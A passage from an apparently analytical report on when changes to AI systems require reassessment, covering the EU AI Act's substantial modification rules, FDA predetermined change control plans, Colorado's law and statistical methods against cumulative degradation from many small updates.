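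One product can fall under more than one of these laws, and the same change may be substantial under one but not another. For example, an update to a recruitment program could make it less fair to older applicants without giving hackers any new way in. That update might be substantial under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

In July 2026, an amending regulation moved machines out of the AI Act's main regime, for reasons reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission must write comparable AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it has to carry over do not include Article 43 of the AI Act, so the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification will apparently decide when a learning robot becomes a new machine. That definition is narrower than the AI Act's. It covers only changes that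 require guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong. If a robot gets worse at recognising people and the remedy is more training, the change may not qualify.

### A retailer's recruitment system

CERRE tests the AI Act's definition on an imaginary case. A retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. Its conformity assessment covers only ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. Later, the retailer's human resources department also uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which were not used to train or validate the original model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether each candidate is suitable for the job.

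CERRE concludes that this is likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. Both parts of the legal test are relevant. Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, so the purpose has changed, and the new data and video feature could alter the system's accuracy and risks. But companies seldom change so much at once, and CERRE's four smaller variants are harder to classify.

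#### More job roles

Here the retailer starts to use the system for every job it advertises, but adds no data or features and still screens only outside candidates. This concerns the part of the test that deals with purpose. In CERRE's view, moving from one listed use to another would normally be substantial. But the retailer is still recruiting, and it is unclear how far a system's purpose can expand within a single listed use before the change becomes substantial.

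The Act's definition of intended purpose gives the stricter side a decent argument, because it includes the "specific context and conditions of use". Here that context was entry-level retail work, and nobody has checked whether the system can rank accountants. However, the retailer has only used the system for something else, without changing it, and the Act might treat that as misuse of an unmodified product. Whether it counts as modification or misuse makes no difference to the rejected accountant, but only a modification leads to a new assessment.

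#### Routine retraining

In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data and the purpose stay the same, so the relevant test is whether retraining affects the system's compliance. Retraining may slightly change how well the model performs for different demographic groups.

Suppose the system used to shortlist 30% of men and 29% of women, and after retraining it shortlists 31% of men and 25% of women. Article 3(23) gives no threshold for deciding whether this change affects compliance. It is also unclear what the first assessment must have foreseen. A vendor can easily write that customers will retrain every year without predicting a six-point gap, so a sensible assessor would want the vendor to have also set limits on the results of retraining. The exception for learning systems may not help the retailer,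 since Recital 128 describes systems that adapt automatically, and here a department decides to retrain.

#### New scoring weights

The HR department might instead use the vendor's configuration screen to change how many points the system gives for factors such as experience and qualifications, and to lower the score a candidate needs to reach the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system now favours different candidates, so the compliance limb could again apply.

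The vendor has a good argument that it foresaw the change to the pass mark, because it built the settings screen for that purpose. The strength of the argument depends on what the vendor tested. If it checked pass marks from 60 to 80 out of 100 and the retailer chooses 65, there is little reason for a new assessment. If the screen also accepts 20 and nobody tested that setting, the vendor foresaw only that someone would change the pass mark. A very low pass mark could also weaken human oversight by giving recruiters more candidates than they can properly consider. CERRE does not settle the case, but suggests that a sufficiently broad first assessment might cover such changes.

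#### A swapped underlying model

In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the system with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. The system's purpose is the same, but there is a strong case that the change affects compliance, because accuracy is one of the requirements. CERRE says the answer depends on whether the swap was foreseen in the first assessment or falls under the exception for continued learning. The exception looks like a poor fit, because the vendor replaced the old model instead of letting it continue to learn.

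A vendor can foresee that the underlying model will be replaced, and can perhaps promise to run certain tests when it is, but it is unclear whether the vendor can foresee a model that doesn't exist yet. The vendor also may not choose when the change happens, because the model's developer can change it too. OpenAI did so between March and June 2023, when GPT-4 kept its name but answered many of the same questions differently. The definition covers "a change to an AI system" without specifying who must make it, so a supplier's update could turn the vendor's product into a new one.

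#### How much to foresee

Whether a change makes a new product depends on what the first assessment covered, so its scope is a commercial decision. CERRE observes that providers can choose how much the assessment covers, and that this choice determines who pays for reassessment later. A vendor that covers only shop assistants saves money at the start but leaves its customers with more uncertainty. Covering every job, a range of settings and yearly retraining requires much more evidence but gives the vendor more freedom afterwards.

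Providers have an incentive to list every change they can foresee in the conformity assessment and test very few of them, and the AI Act's wording only modestly limits this. For systems that keep learning, Recital 128 requires the provider to have both determined the changes in advance and assessed them. For other changes, Article 3(23) in effect requires only that they were foreseen or planned in the conformity assessment. Arguably, a change belongs in that assessment only if somebody has examined its consequences, and regulators should insist on this.

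### Systems without an assessed purpose

A general-purpose chat assistant usually reaches the market without a conformity assessment, because its provider doesn't sell it as a high-risk system. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification then can't be applied, because no first assessment exists that could have foreseen a change, nobody has assessed an intended purpose, and the high-risk requirements don't apply. The assistant could gain a memory, a payment tool and a new underlying model within a month without being substantially modified in the Act's sense.

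For such systems, the Act uses a different trigger, which is a change of intended purpose that makes a system high-risk. This works well when the change is deliberate. In one of CERRE's examples, a company connects a general-purpose system to a prepared prompt, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has built a high-risk recruitment system, even though it hasn't altered the model.

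The rule works badly when a system's purpose changes gradually. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant. People in HR use it to summarise CVs, then some of them ask it for tables comparing candidates, but still rank the candidates themselves. At a university, lecturers use a similar assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' papers by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether either use is enough to make the organisation the provider of a high-risk system. If the threshold is low, many employers and universities would become providers. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent with access to a company's files might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment.

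Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would put more of the burden on the original provider. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing contradicts it. Some general assistants might then need a conformity assessment, which would provide a baseline for judging later changes, though an incomplete one, because an assessor can't test every use of a general-purpose product.

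The same difficulty affects the general-purpose AI models that systems are built on. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that Article 3(23) does not translate directly to these models, which have no intended purpose. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they propose measuring how much its behaviour has changed. This could be done by comparing the abilities and individual answers of the two versions or, with less work, by using proxies such as the amount of computation and data that went into the change. Policymakers would still have to choose the threshold.

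### Older systems and "significant changes"

Article 111(2) sets a separate rule for high-risk systems that were on the market before the Act's high-risk requirements start to apply. The requirements cover these systems only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date onwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems haven't changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page shows the new wording next to the old.

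The legislators explained in 2026 that the exemption applies to a whole type and model, not only to individual copies already in use. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling that system to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same.

Article 111(2) and Recital 177 differ on which changes end the exemption. The article mentions only changes in design, while the recital refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose" and adds that significant change is equivalent in substance to substantial modification. If the recital is right, a vendor that starts marketing its old screening tool for promotions would lose the exemption. Under the article alone, the vendor could argue that the design is the same.

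The equivalence also fails for many older systems, because substantial modification depends on what was planned for in the first conformity assessment, and these systems never had one under the Act. On a strict reading, this makes them easier to bring under the Act, since their providers can't point to an assessment that covered the change. But when a system learns, it is uncertain whether its design has changed at all. An engineer could argue that a model that updates itself every week is working as designed, even when its decisions no longer resemble those of the version first sold.

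The rule gives vendors a reason not to change old systems, even when changing them would make them safer. A company with an unassessed tool that treats some applicants unfairly might hesitate to rebuild it, because the rebuilt tool would have to meet requirements that did not apply to the old one.

### The new dates and the missing guidelines

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 to Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did so through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

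For now, the retailer has no duty under the AI Act to have its system reassessed. The delay also moved the cut-off for the exemption for older systems, so a recruitment tool first sold between August 2026 and December 2027 can now qualify. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the start. Companies are putting a great many AI tools on the market during these sixteen months.

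The Commission must publish guidelines on how the rules on substantial modification work in practice. The amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* page gives no deadline for them, although another set of guidelines in the same list is due by 1 August 2027. The Commission had planned to issue the substantial modification guidelines during 2026, but by early December it apparently had not done so. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft the Commission published in May covers only which systems are high-risk.

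CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and don't count as substantial, and to distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and the people who oversee it. EU guidance on medical devices already pairs examples of significant and minor software changes with a flowchart. CERRE also wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. This concern is reasonable, but it also suits companies that update often. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or comments.

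The Commission has moved faster on cybersecurity. Its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 27 July 2026, covers substantial modification, and includes 67 practical examples in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. An AI provider can use the guidance's method of comparing an update with the original risk assessment, but will have to decide for itself how much unfairness or inaccuracy is too much.

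## Can changes be approved before they happen?

Under the AI Act, a provider decides how many future changes to cover in its first assessment, but the Act gives little detail about the evidence the provider needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed method. When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can describe the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

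### From locked algorithms to change plans

Most AI medical devices reach the US market by one of three routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. A device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale can get 510(k) clearance. New kinds of lower-risk device use the De Novo route. After authorisation, a manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

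That rule works less well for AI than for a pump or a scanner that changes every few years. A manufacturer might want to retrain a model whenever it has enough new data, and each retraining could require another application.

At first the FDA mostly avoided the problem by authorising "locked" algorithms, which don't change as people use them, unlike adaptive algorithms, which keep learning. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked. A manufacturer can improve a locked device only by replacing it with a new version.

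In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will check them. Congress authorised such plans in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under the new section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer does not need to submit another application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers medical devices in general, with or without AI.

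The FDA finalised its advice for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. In the current edition, from August 2025, the FDA asks for the same three parts. According to The FDA Group, the reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

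### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might retrain a model on more scans of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. It might also adapt the device to a particular group within the population for which the FDA has already authorised it. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

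The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle new data, retrain and test the model, and deliver each update to users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, which gives some protection against small losses in performance adding up. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

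The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, first one at a time and then together, because changes that are harmless on their own can interact badly. For instance, a manufacturer might make its software compatible with a new scanner and then retrain it entirely on images from the old one.

The FDA therefore approves a procedure and a set of limits, and doesn't need to see the retrained model before doctors start using it. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file. This requires considerable trust in the manufacturer, though departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law. If the FDA discovered a departure, it could seek to seize the device or get a court order against the company.

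### Automatic and local changes

A plan must make clear whether software will apply the changes automatically or a person will take part. It must also distinguish global changes, which are the same for every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. These choices can combine in four ways:

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | An engineer approves a retrained model and sends it to every hospital | An engineer adjusts the model for one hospital |
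| **Automatic** | Software retrains the model overnight and updates every hospital | Each hospital's copy keeps learning from its own patients |

Automatic local change most closely resembles a model that learns separately for each user. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but suggests limiting what they can do and discussing them with the agency before applying. A plan with local changes should also explain which characteristics of a hospital or its patients justify a different version.

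Local changes are hard to test because a hospital may not have enough patients. If a manufacturer needs 400 people with a disease to measure accuracy properly, and a hospital sees 40 a year, testing that hospital's version on its own patients would take ten years. The manufacturer could combine patients from similar hospitals, but that would only measure the model's average performance across those hospitals.

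### A plan with numbers

The FDA's examples use letters where a real plan would have numbers. The invented plan below is for software that examines photographs of the retina and refers adults with suspected diabetic eye disease to a specialist. In its original test, the software flagged 90% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 85% of those without it (its specificity).

| Element | The manufacturer's commitment |
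|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on new photographs of adults with diabetes, taken with the same types of camera |
| Release | At most four updates a year, each approved by a person and identical for every clinic |
| Test data | 2,000 new patients, 400 with the disease, whose photographs the developers never see |
| Sensitivity | The 95% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely above −3 percentage points |
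| Specificity | The 95% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely above −2 percentage points |
| Subgroups | Measured sensitivity must not fall by more than 5 points in any listed age, sex or ethnic group |
| Rollback | Specialists examine a random sample of patients each month; if sensitivity falls below 85%, the manufacturer restores the previous version within a day |

The original version and the new one read the same photographs. The confidence interval matters because a small measured improvement could be luck. Let $n$ be the number of patients with the disease, $b$ the number whom only the new version flags, and $c$ the number whom only the original flags. The change in sensitivity and its approximate 95% interval are

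$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad d \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

#### An update that passes

After retraining, version 2 flags 18 patients the original missed and misses 10 the original flagged. Sensitivity rises by 2 percentage points, from 90% (360 of 400) to 92% (368 of 400). The confidence interval for this gain runs from −0.6 to +4.6 points, which is entirely above the limit of −3.

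Among the 1,600 people without the disease, version 2 corrects 32 of the original's false positives but introduces 40 new ones. The change in specificity is −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.5, which also passes.

The subgroup check is much less reliable. Of the 50 patients over 75 who have the disease, the original flagged 45 and version 2 flags 43. That is a fall of 4 percentage points, so version 2 passes, but one more missed patient would have made the fall 6 points and stopped the release. The manufacturer could recruit more older patients, at some cost, or accept that chance will sometimes decide the result.

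Testing many versions also makes it more likely that a worse one will pass by chance. A version whose true sensitivity has fallen by exactly 3 points has about a 2.5% probability of passing the sensitivity test. If a company tests 40 such versions, each on fresh patients, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.975^{40}$, or about 64%. A plan should therefore limit how many versions the company may test, as well as how many it may release. This matters most for automatic updates, since software can produce a new version every night.

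#### An update that needs a new submission

The manufacturer then trains version 3 on the same photographs to detect glaucoma, another eye disease. Version 3 performs very well, but the manufacturer has to apply again because the plan covered only diabetic eye disease. Nobody has agreed on how to test for glaucoma or what a missed case would mean for a patient.

The result is the same in one of the FDA's own examples, where software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays also learns to spot collapsed lungs with equal accuracy but still needs a new submission. In another example, a company retrains its ultrasound software and wants to advertise better performance in some of the children the software already covers. The company must apply again because the plan didn't include that change.

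A change allowed by the plan can also need a new submission if the company tests it differently from how the plan specified. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allowed retraining for a particular group of patients, but the manufacturer had to replace the agreed standard for determining the correct answer, so the test results no longer showed what the FDA had agreed they would.

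### Plans in practice

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users were reported for about 72% of the 43. Dabek's team thought low use might be a missed opportunity to improve devices, but couldn't identify what was stopping manufacturers from using the plans.

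One plan has a published result. It covers Fibresolve, a device made by the company IMVARIA that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the authorised version with an updated one on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The update added a second neural network and took account of age, sex and lung capacity. When the lung measurement was missing, the device used the original model.

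Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% (from 34 to 37 of the 83 patients with the disease). The interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The plan allowed a fall of up to 10 points, as long as the update still met the original minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so the update passed easily.

This is good evidence that the update didn't make the device much worse, but weak evidence of improvement. An update can also pass a comparison with the old version and still have that version's weaknesses. In patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. The test used the same patients on whom the company had validated the original, which makes the comparison fair, but a company that keeps reusing patients may gradually learn what works only for them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will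 prevent this.

Fibresolve is also still a locked device, because its developers made one planned change and then fixed the model again. Dabek's count doesn't identify any device that learns from patients as doctors use it, and there appears to be no publicly known example among authorised devices. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a change plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning. Experience with change plans has so far mostly involved scheduled updates, which are much easier to test than continual learning.

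Other countries are interested in the approach. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for change plans in 2023. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for regulators who want to adopt such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

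### The AI Act's exception for learning systems

The AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, a change to the system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first conformity assessment. The provider must also describe the change in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

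The provider of a recruitment tool might declare that the tool will update its rankings every week from recruiters' decisions. The provider might also promise to keep the shortlisting rates for men and women within three percentage points of each other, and to stop the tool from learning if the gap grows larger. As long as the tool stays within those limits, the provider has a good case that no new assessment is due.

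But the Act doesn't explicitly require a limit like that. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about predetermined changes, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow. A provider could write "the system will improve through use", but that wouldn't predetermine the changes because it doesn't rule any out.

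Another difference from the FDA's method is that nobody outside the company providing a recruitment tool has to approve the plan beforehand. The company assesses its own system, so it also chooses the future changes, sets the limits and decides whether they are good enough.

The exception also applies to each system separately. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to alert staff that a patient is getting worse. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive estimates with a different meaning from those they were tested on, so the alerts may get worse even though nobody has changed the alert system. The FDA at least asks manufacturers whether they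 need to test an updated device together with others that use its output.

#### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Providers must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. These duties still apply when a change has been predetermined.

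Retraining the retina software could start a feedback loop. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and the software flags 90 of them. Specialists examine those 90 and confirm the diagnosis. The other ten go home, and their records show no disease. If the manufacturer retrains the software on these records, the training data will label ten sick patients as healthy, and the software will probably miss more people like them.

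The same records can also make the test misleading. They show only the 90 cases that the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Even strict numerical limits in a change plan would then be useless. The manufacturer can avoid this by having specialists examine a random sample of all patients, including those the software cleared. This costs money and takes up specialists' time, which the software was partly meant to save.

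### Colorado's version

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, included a similar exception. The law aimed to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. It required deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A change that came from continued learning didn't count if the deployer or its contractor had predetermined it in the first impact assessment and the technical documentation included it.

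The Colorado law gave the job of predetermining changes to the deployer, while the AI Act gives it to the provider. Colorado's choice makes some sense when a system learns from a particular employer's decisions, because the employer knows more about them than the software company does. But a small employer may not know how to predict what a model will learn. Colorado's definition of a modification also covered only deliberate changes, so a company could argue that unplanned learning was never a modification and didn't need the exception.

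Colorado's legislature rewrote the law in 2026, and the new version apparently no longer requires the impact assessments. Without them, deployers have no document in which to specify a change in advance, so the 2024 exception probably can't survive in its original form. It is still a useful example of how to draft such an exception.

### Does the method work for general-purpose models?

The retina software has one task, and specialists can establish the right answer for each patient. The manufacturer also knows what kind of patients to recruit for a test. A general-purpose model has no fixed task or group of users. People ask it to write poems, plan holidays and fix programs, and many requests have no single correct answer. Keeping errors low in one task may also say little about how the model behaves in another, as the experiments with insecure code showed. On this view, a change plan for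 a general-purpose model would be either too narrow to cover what matters or too vague to restrict anything.

The FDA is struggling with a smaller version of this problem. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can accept open-ended requests, do several tasks and give different answers to similar questions. In the discussion paper, the agency asks about testing a device's competencies before release and monitoring it afterwards, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitor their devices more closely.

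Another idea in the paper is for developers of general-purpose models to give the FDA a file about a model, so that several device makers could rely on the same file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

These are questions for consultation, and the FDA's discussion paper proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In October, US and UK officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

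The best reply to the objection is that a change plan can set conditions for release without predicting what a model will learn. For the retina software, the FDA asks what the manufacturer will measure after retraining and which results would prevent a release. It doesn't ask what the new weights will be, since nobody knows that in advance. Even if nobody can limit in advance how far fine-tuning will shift a model's behaviour, a developer can refuse to release a version whose measured behaviour has shifted too far.

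A developer could therefore write a plan for particular uses and dangers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model can test every new version of the model on the same set of job applications. The model's developer could commit to a maximum rate at which the model complies with harmful requests, or promise not to release a version that gives more help with biological weapons. Cursor already checks new versions of its coding model in a similar way, though it sets its own standards and no regulator approves them.

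This reply is convincing for the recruitment tool, which has a defined job even though its underlying model doesn't. It is only partly convincing for the model itself, because a fixed list of tests can miss the change that matters, as Dubiński and colleagues found. A change plan could make updates to a general-purpose model safer, and developers who update their models frequently should probably have one. But advance approval would cover only changes in the behaviour measured under the plan, so a developer couldn't honestly describe the rest of the model as approved in advance.

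## Can many small changes add up to an untested system?

A developer can test every update to an AI system, release only those that pass, and still end up with a much worse system than it started with. The tests may allow small losses that add up. They may also occasionally pass a harmful update by mistake, and with enough updates, at least one such mistake becomes likely.

### Small losses and rare mistakes

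Suppose a program detects 90% of the patients who have a disease, and its maker may release any update that lowers this rate, called sensitivity, by no more than one percentage point from the version in use. The maker releases an update every month, and each one lowers sensitivity by one point. After a year, sensitivity is $90 - 12 \times 1 = 78\%$. The program now misses 22 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10, although every update met the rule and every test result was correct.

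No finite test can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so developers borrow the non-inferiority test from drug research, which checks that the new version isn't worse by more than a set margin. The invented plan for the retina software allowed a margin of three points, measured from the original version so that a series of small losses couldn't add up unnoticed.

Tests can also give wrong results, and the retina example showed how the risk grows with the number of versions tested. If a test has a 5% chance of approving a harmful update and a developer submits twenty harmful updates, the chance that at least one is approved is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, provided the results are independent. If the updates share a flaw and the developer tests them all on the same patients, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance could be much closer to 5%. The average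 number of wrongful approvals is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ in both cases. A five-hour cycle like the one Cursor described for its coding model would produce about 200 updates in six weeks, so only one in ten would have to be harmful to reach twenty. Sun, Zeng and Wang point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) that, with independent results, the chance of at least one wrongful approval approaches 100% as harmful updates continue, even if every test uses new data.

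A 5% error rate is also optimistic for some common rules. Many developers accept any update that scores higher than the current version. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this rule on five collections of prediction tasks and found that 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement. The figure was 38% to 64% among updates that had seemed to gain half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had seemed to gain more than two points. Higher scores are therefore the weakest evidence of improvement for small updates, which developers are most tempted to approve without much scrutiny.

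Blocking an update only when a test detects harm can be even worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 0.20, four times the permitted loss, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. Under this rule, the update passes about 56% of the time. If the developer instead has to show that the loss is within the limit, the update passes less than 0.1% of the time. Blocking only on detected harm also rewards weak testing, since a company that tests fewer patients is less likely to detect harm.

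### Bio-creep

A new drug can be approved if it is not much worse than an existing one, and it can then become the standard for the next drug. Approved drugs can gradually get worse this way, which researchers call "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing could happen to medical AI under the change plans that the FDA had just proposed.

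In the simulations, a manufacturer kept proposing new versions of a program for detecting a disease. A new version was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them. The policies differed in which earlier version the manufacturer had to compare each new one with. In one simulation the proposals steadily got worse. In another they improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

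| Policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version (moving baseline) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version (fixed baseline) | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. With a moving baseline, about nine updates passed on average, and specificity fell by almost as much as sensitivity.

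The fixed baseline prevented most of this decline but did badly in the second simulation. A fixed baseline protects only a product's original performance, which was poor in that simulation, so a later version could lose much of what the product had gained and still beat the original. The manufacturer made more than 40 updates under this policy and ended five points below the result with a moving baseline.

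Comparing each proposal with every approved version worked well in both cases. A developer with hundreds of old versions could probably get most of the benefit by comparing each proposal with only the original and the best version so far.

Feng and colleagues designed their first simulation to cause bio-creep, so it can't show how often real manufacturers would cause it. But a manufacturer could cause it without being dishonest, for example by simplifying a program to make it cheaper or by training it on patients unlike those it will later be used on.

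A more serious limitation is that the protection depends on fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, conditions changed so that different versions were better at different times. The most careful policy approved updates that looked good only at the time, and finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a program that was never updated. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), states that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

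### A total budget for mistakes

A developer can limit wrongful approvals by setting a total error budget and dividing it among the tests. To keep the chance of any wrongful approval below 5% over twenty updates, it can run each test at a level of $5\%/20 = 0.25\%$. The results don't have to be independent, because the chance of at least one wrongful approval is never greater than the sum of the chances for the individual tests.

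A stricter significance level makes useful updates more likely to fail. An update with an 80% chance of passing a test at the usual 5% level has only about a 37% chance at the 0.25% level with the same number of patients. Restoring the 80% chance would take slightly more than twice as many patients.

If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the developer can give each test a smaller share than the one before. With a total budget of $\delta$, test number $k$ gets

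$$\delta_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ even if the updates never end. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. Later tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of $k$.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses a budget of this kind and reduces how much experts have to check. Most updates leave most answers unchanged, and a case on which both versions agree can't show which is more accurate. If the two versions disagree on only 0.5% of cases, the new one can't have lost more than 0.5 points of accuracy, and no expert has to check anything. When they disagree more often, experts check a sample of the disagreements. In tests on recorded data, 56% of harmless updates needed no expert answers. When experts did have to check, they checked a median of 327 answers, compared with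 2,906 if they had checked every case. The method doesn't cover open-ended writing, where two good answers rarely match.

Balachandran's claim that the budget rules out bio-creep holds for wrongful approvals but not for permitted losses. Each test compares an update only with the version it replaces, so all twelve updates in the opening example could be correctly approved even though each loses one point. To catch the accumulated loss, the developer would also have to test against the original version, which takes more expert answers as the current version drifts further from it. The number needed grows with the square of the disagreement rate, so if disagreement rises from 2% to 10%, the developer may need about 25 times as many.

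Feng and colleagues found that an error budget for the whole life of a product was too strict in most cases. Their policy instead limited errors within a moving window of 15 rounds, and recovered its budget as old tests left the window. It still slowed improvement. When the manufacturer proposed large, real improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this policy, compared with 77.1% under the moving baseline and 79.0% under approving everything. All three reached about 80% in the end, so patients did get the improvements, but late.

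Another option is to limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, which allows a few mistakes if there are many good updates. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested this in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* on AI agents that rewrote their own instructions, memory and tools over 30 rounds. When the agents kept any change with a higher score, they accepted about half of the useful updates, but on average 45.59% of the updates they accepted brought no improvement. With the new method, TRUST, that share fell to 2.78%.

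TRUST accepted only about one in seven useful updates, but the agents finished with an average gain of 24.8 points, slightly more than the 23.6 points from accepting every update that raised the score, because they kept their earlier gains. Stricter budgets, which limited the chance of making even one mistake, did much worse. One method never accepted an update, and another accepted three across all its runs.

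These results suggest that careful testing need not stop progress, but the formal guarantee is much weaker than the results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to be at least ten points worse than the versions they replaced. The scores also came from reading questions and programming problems, so they don't measure whether the agents kept refusing harmful requests.

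### Fresh test data

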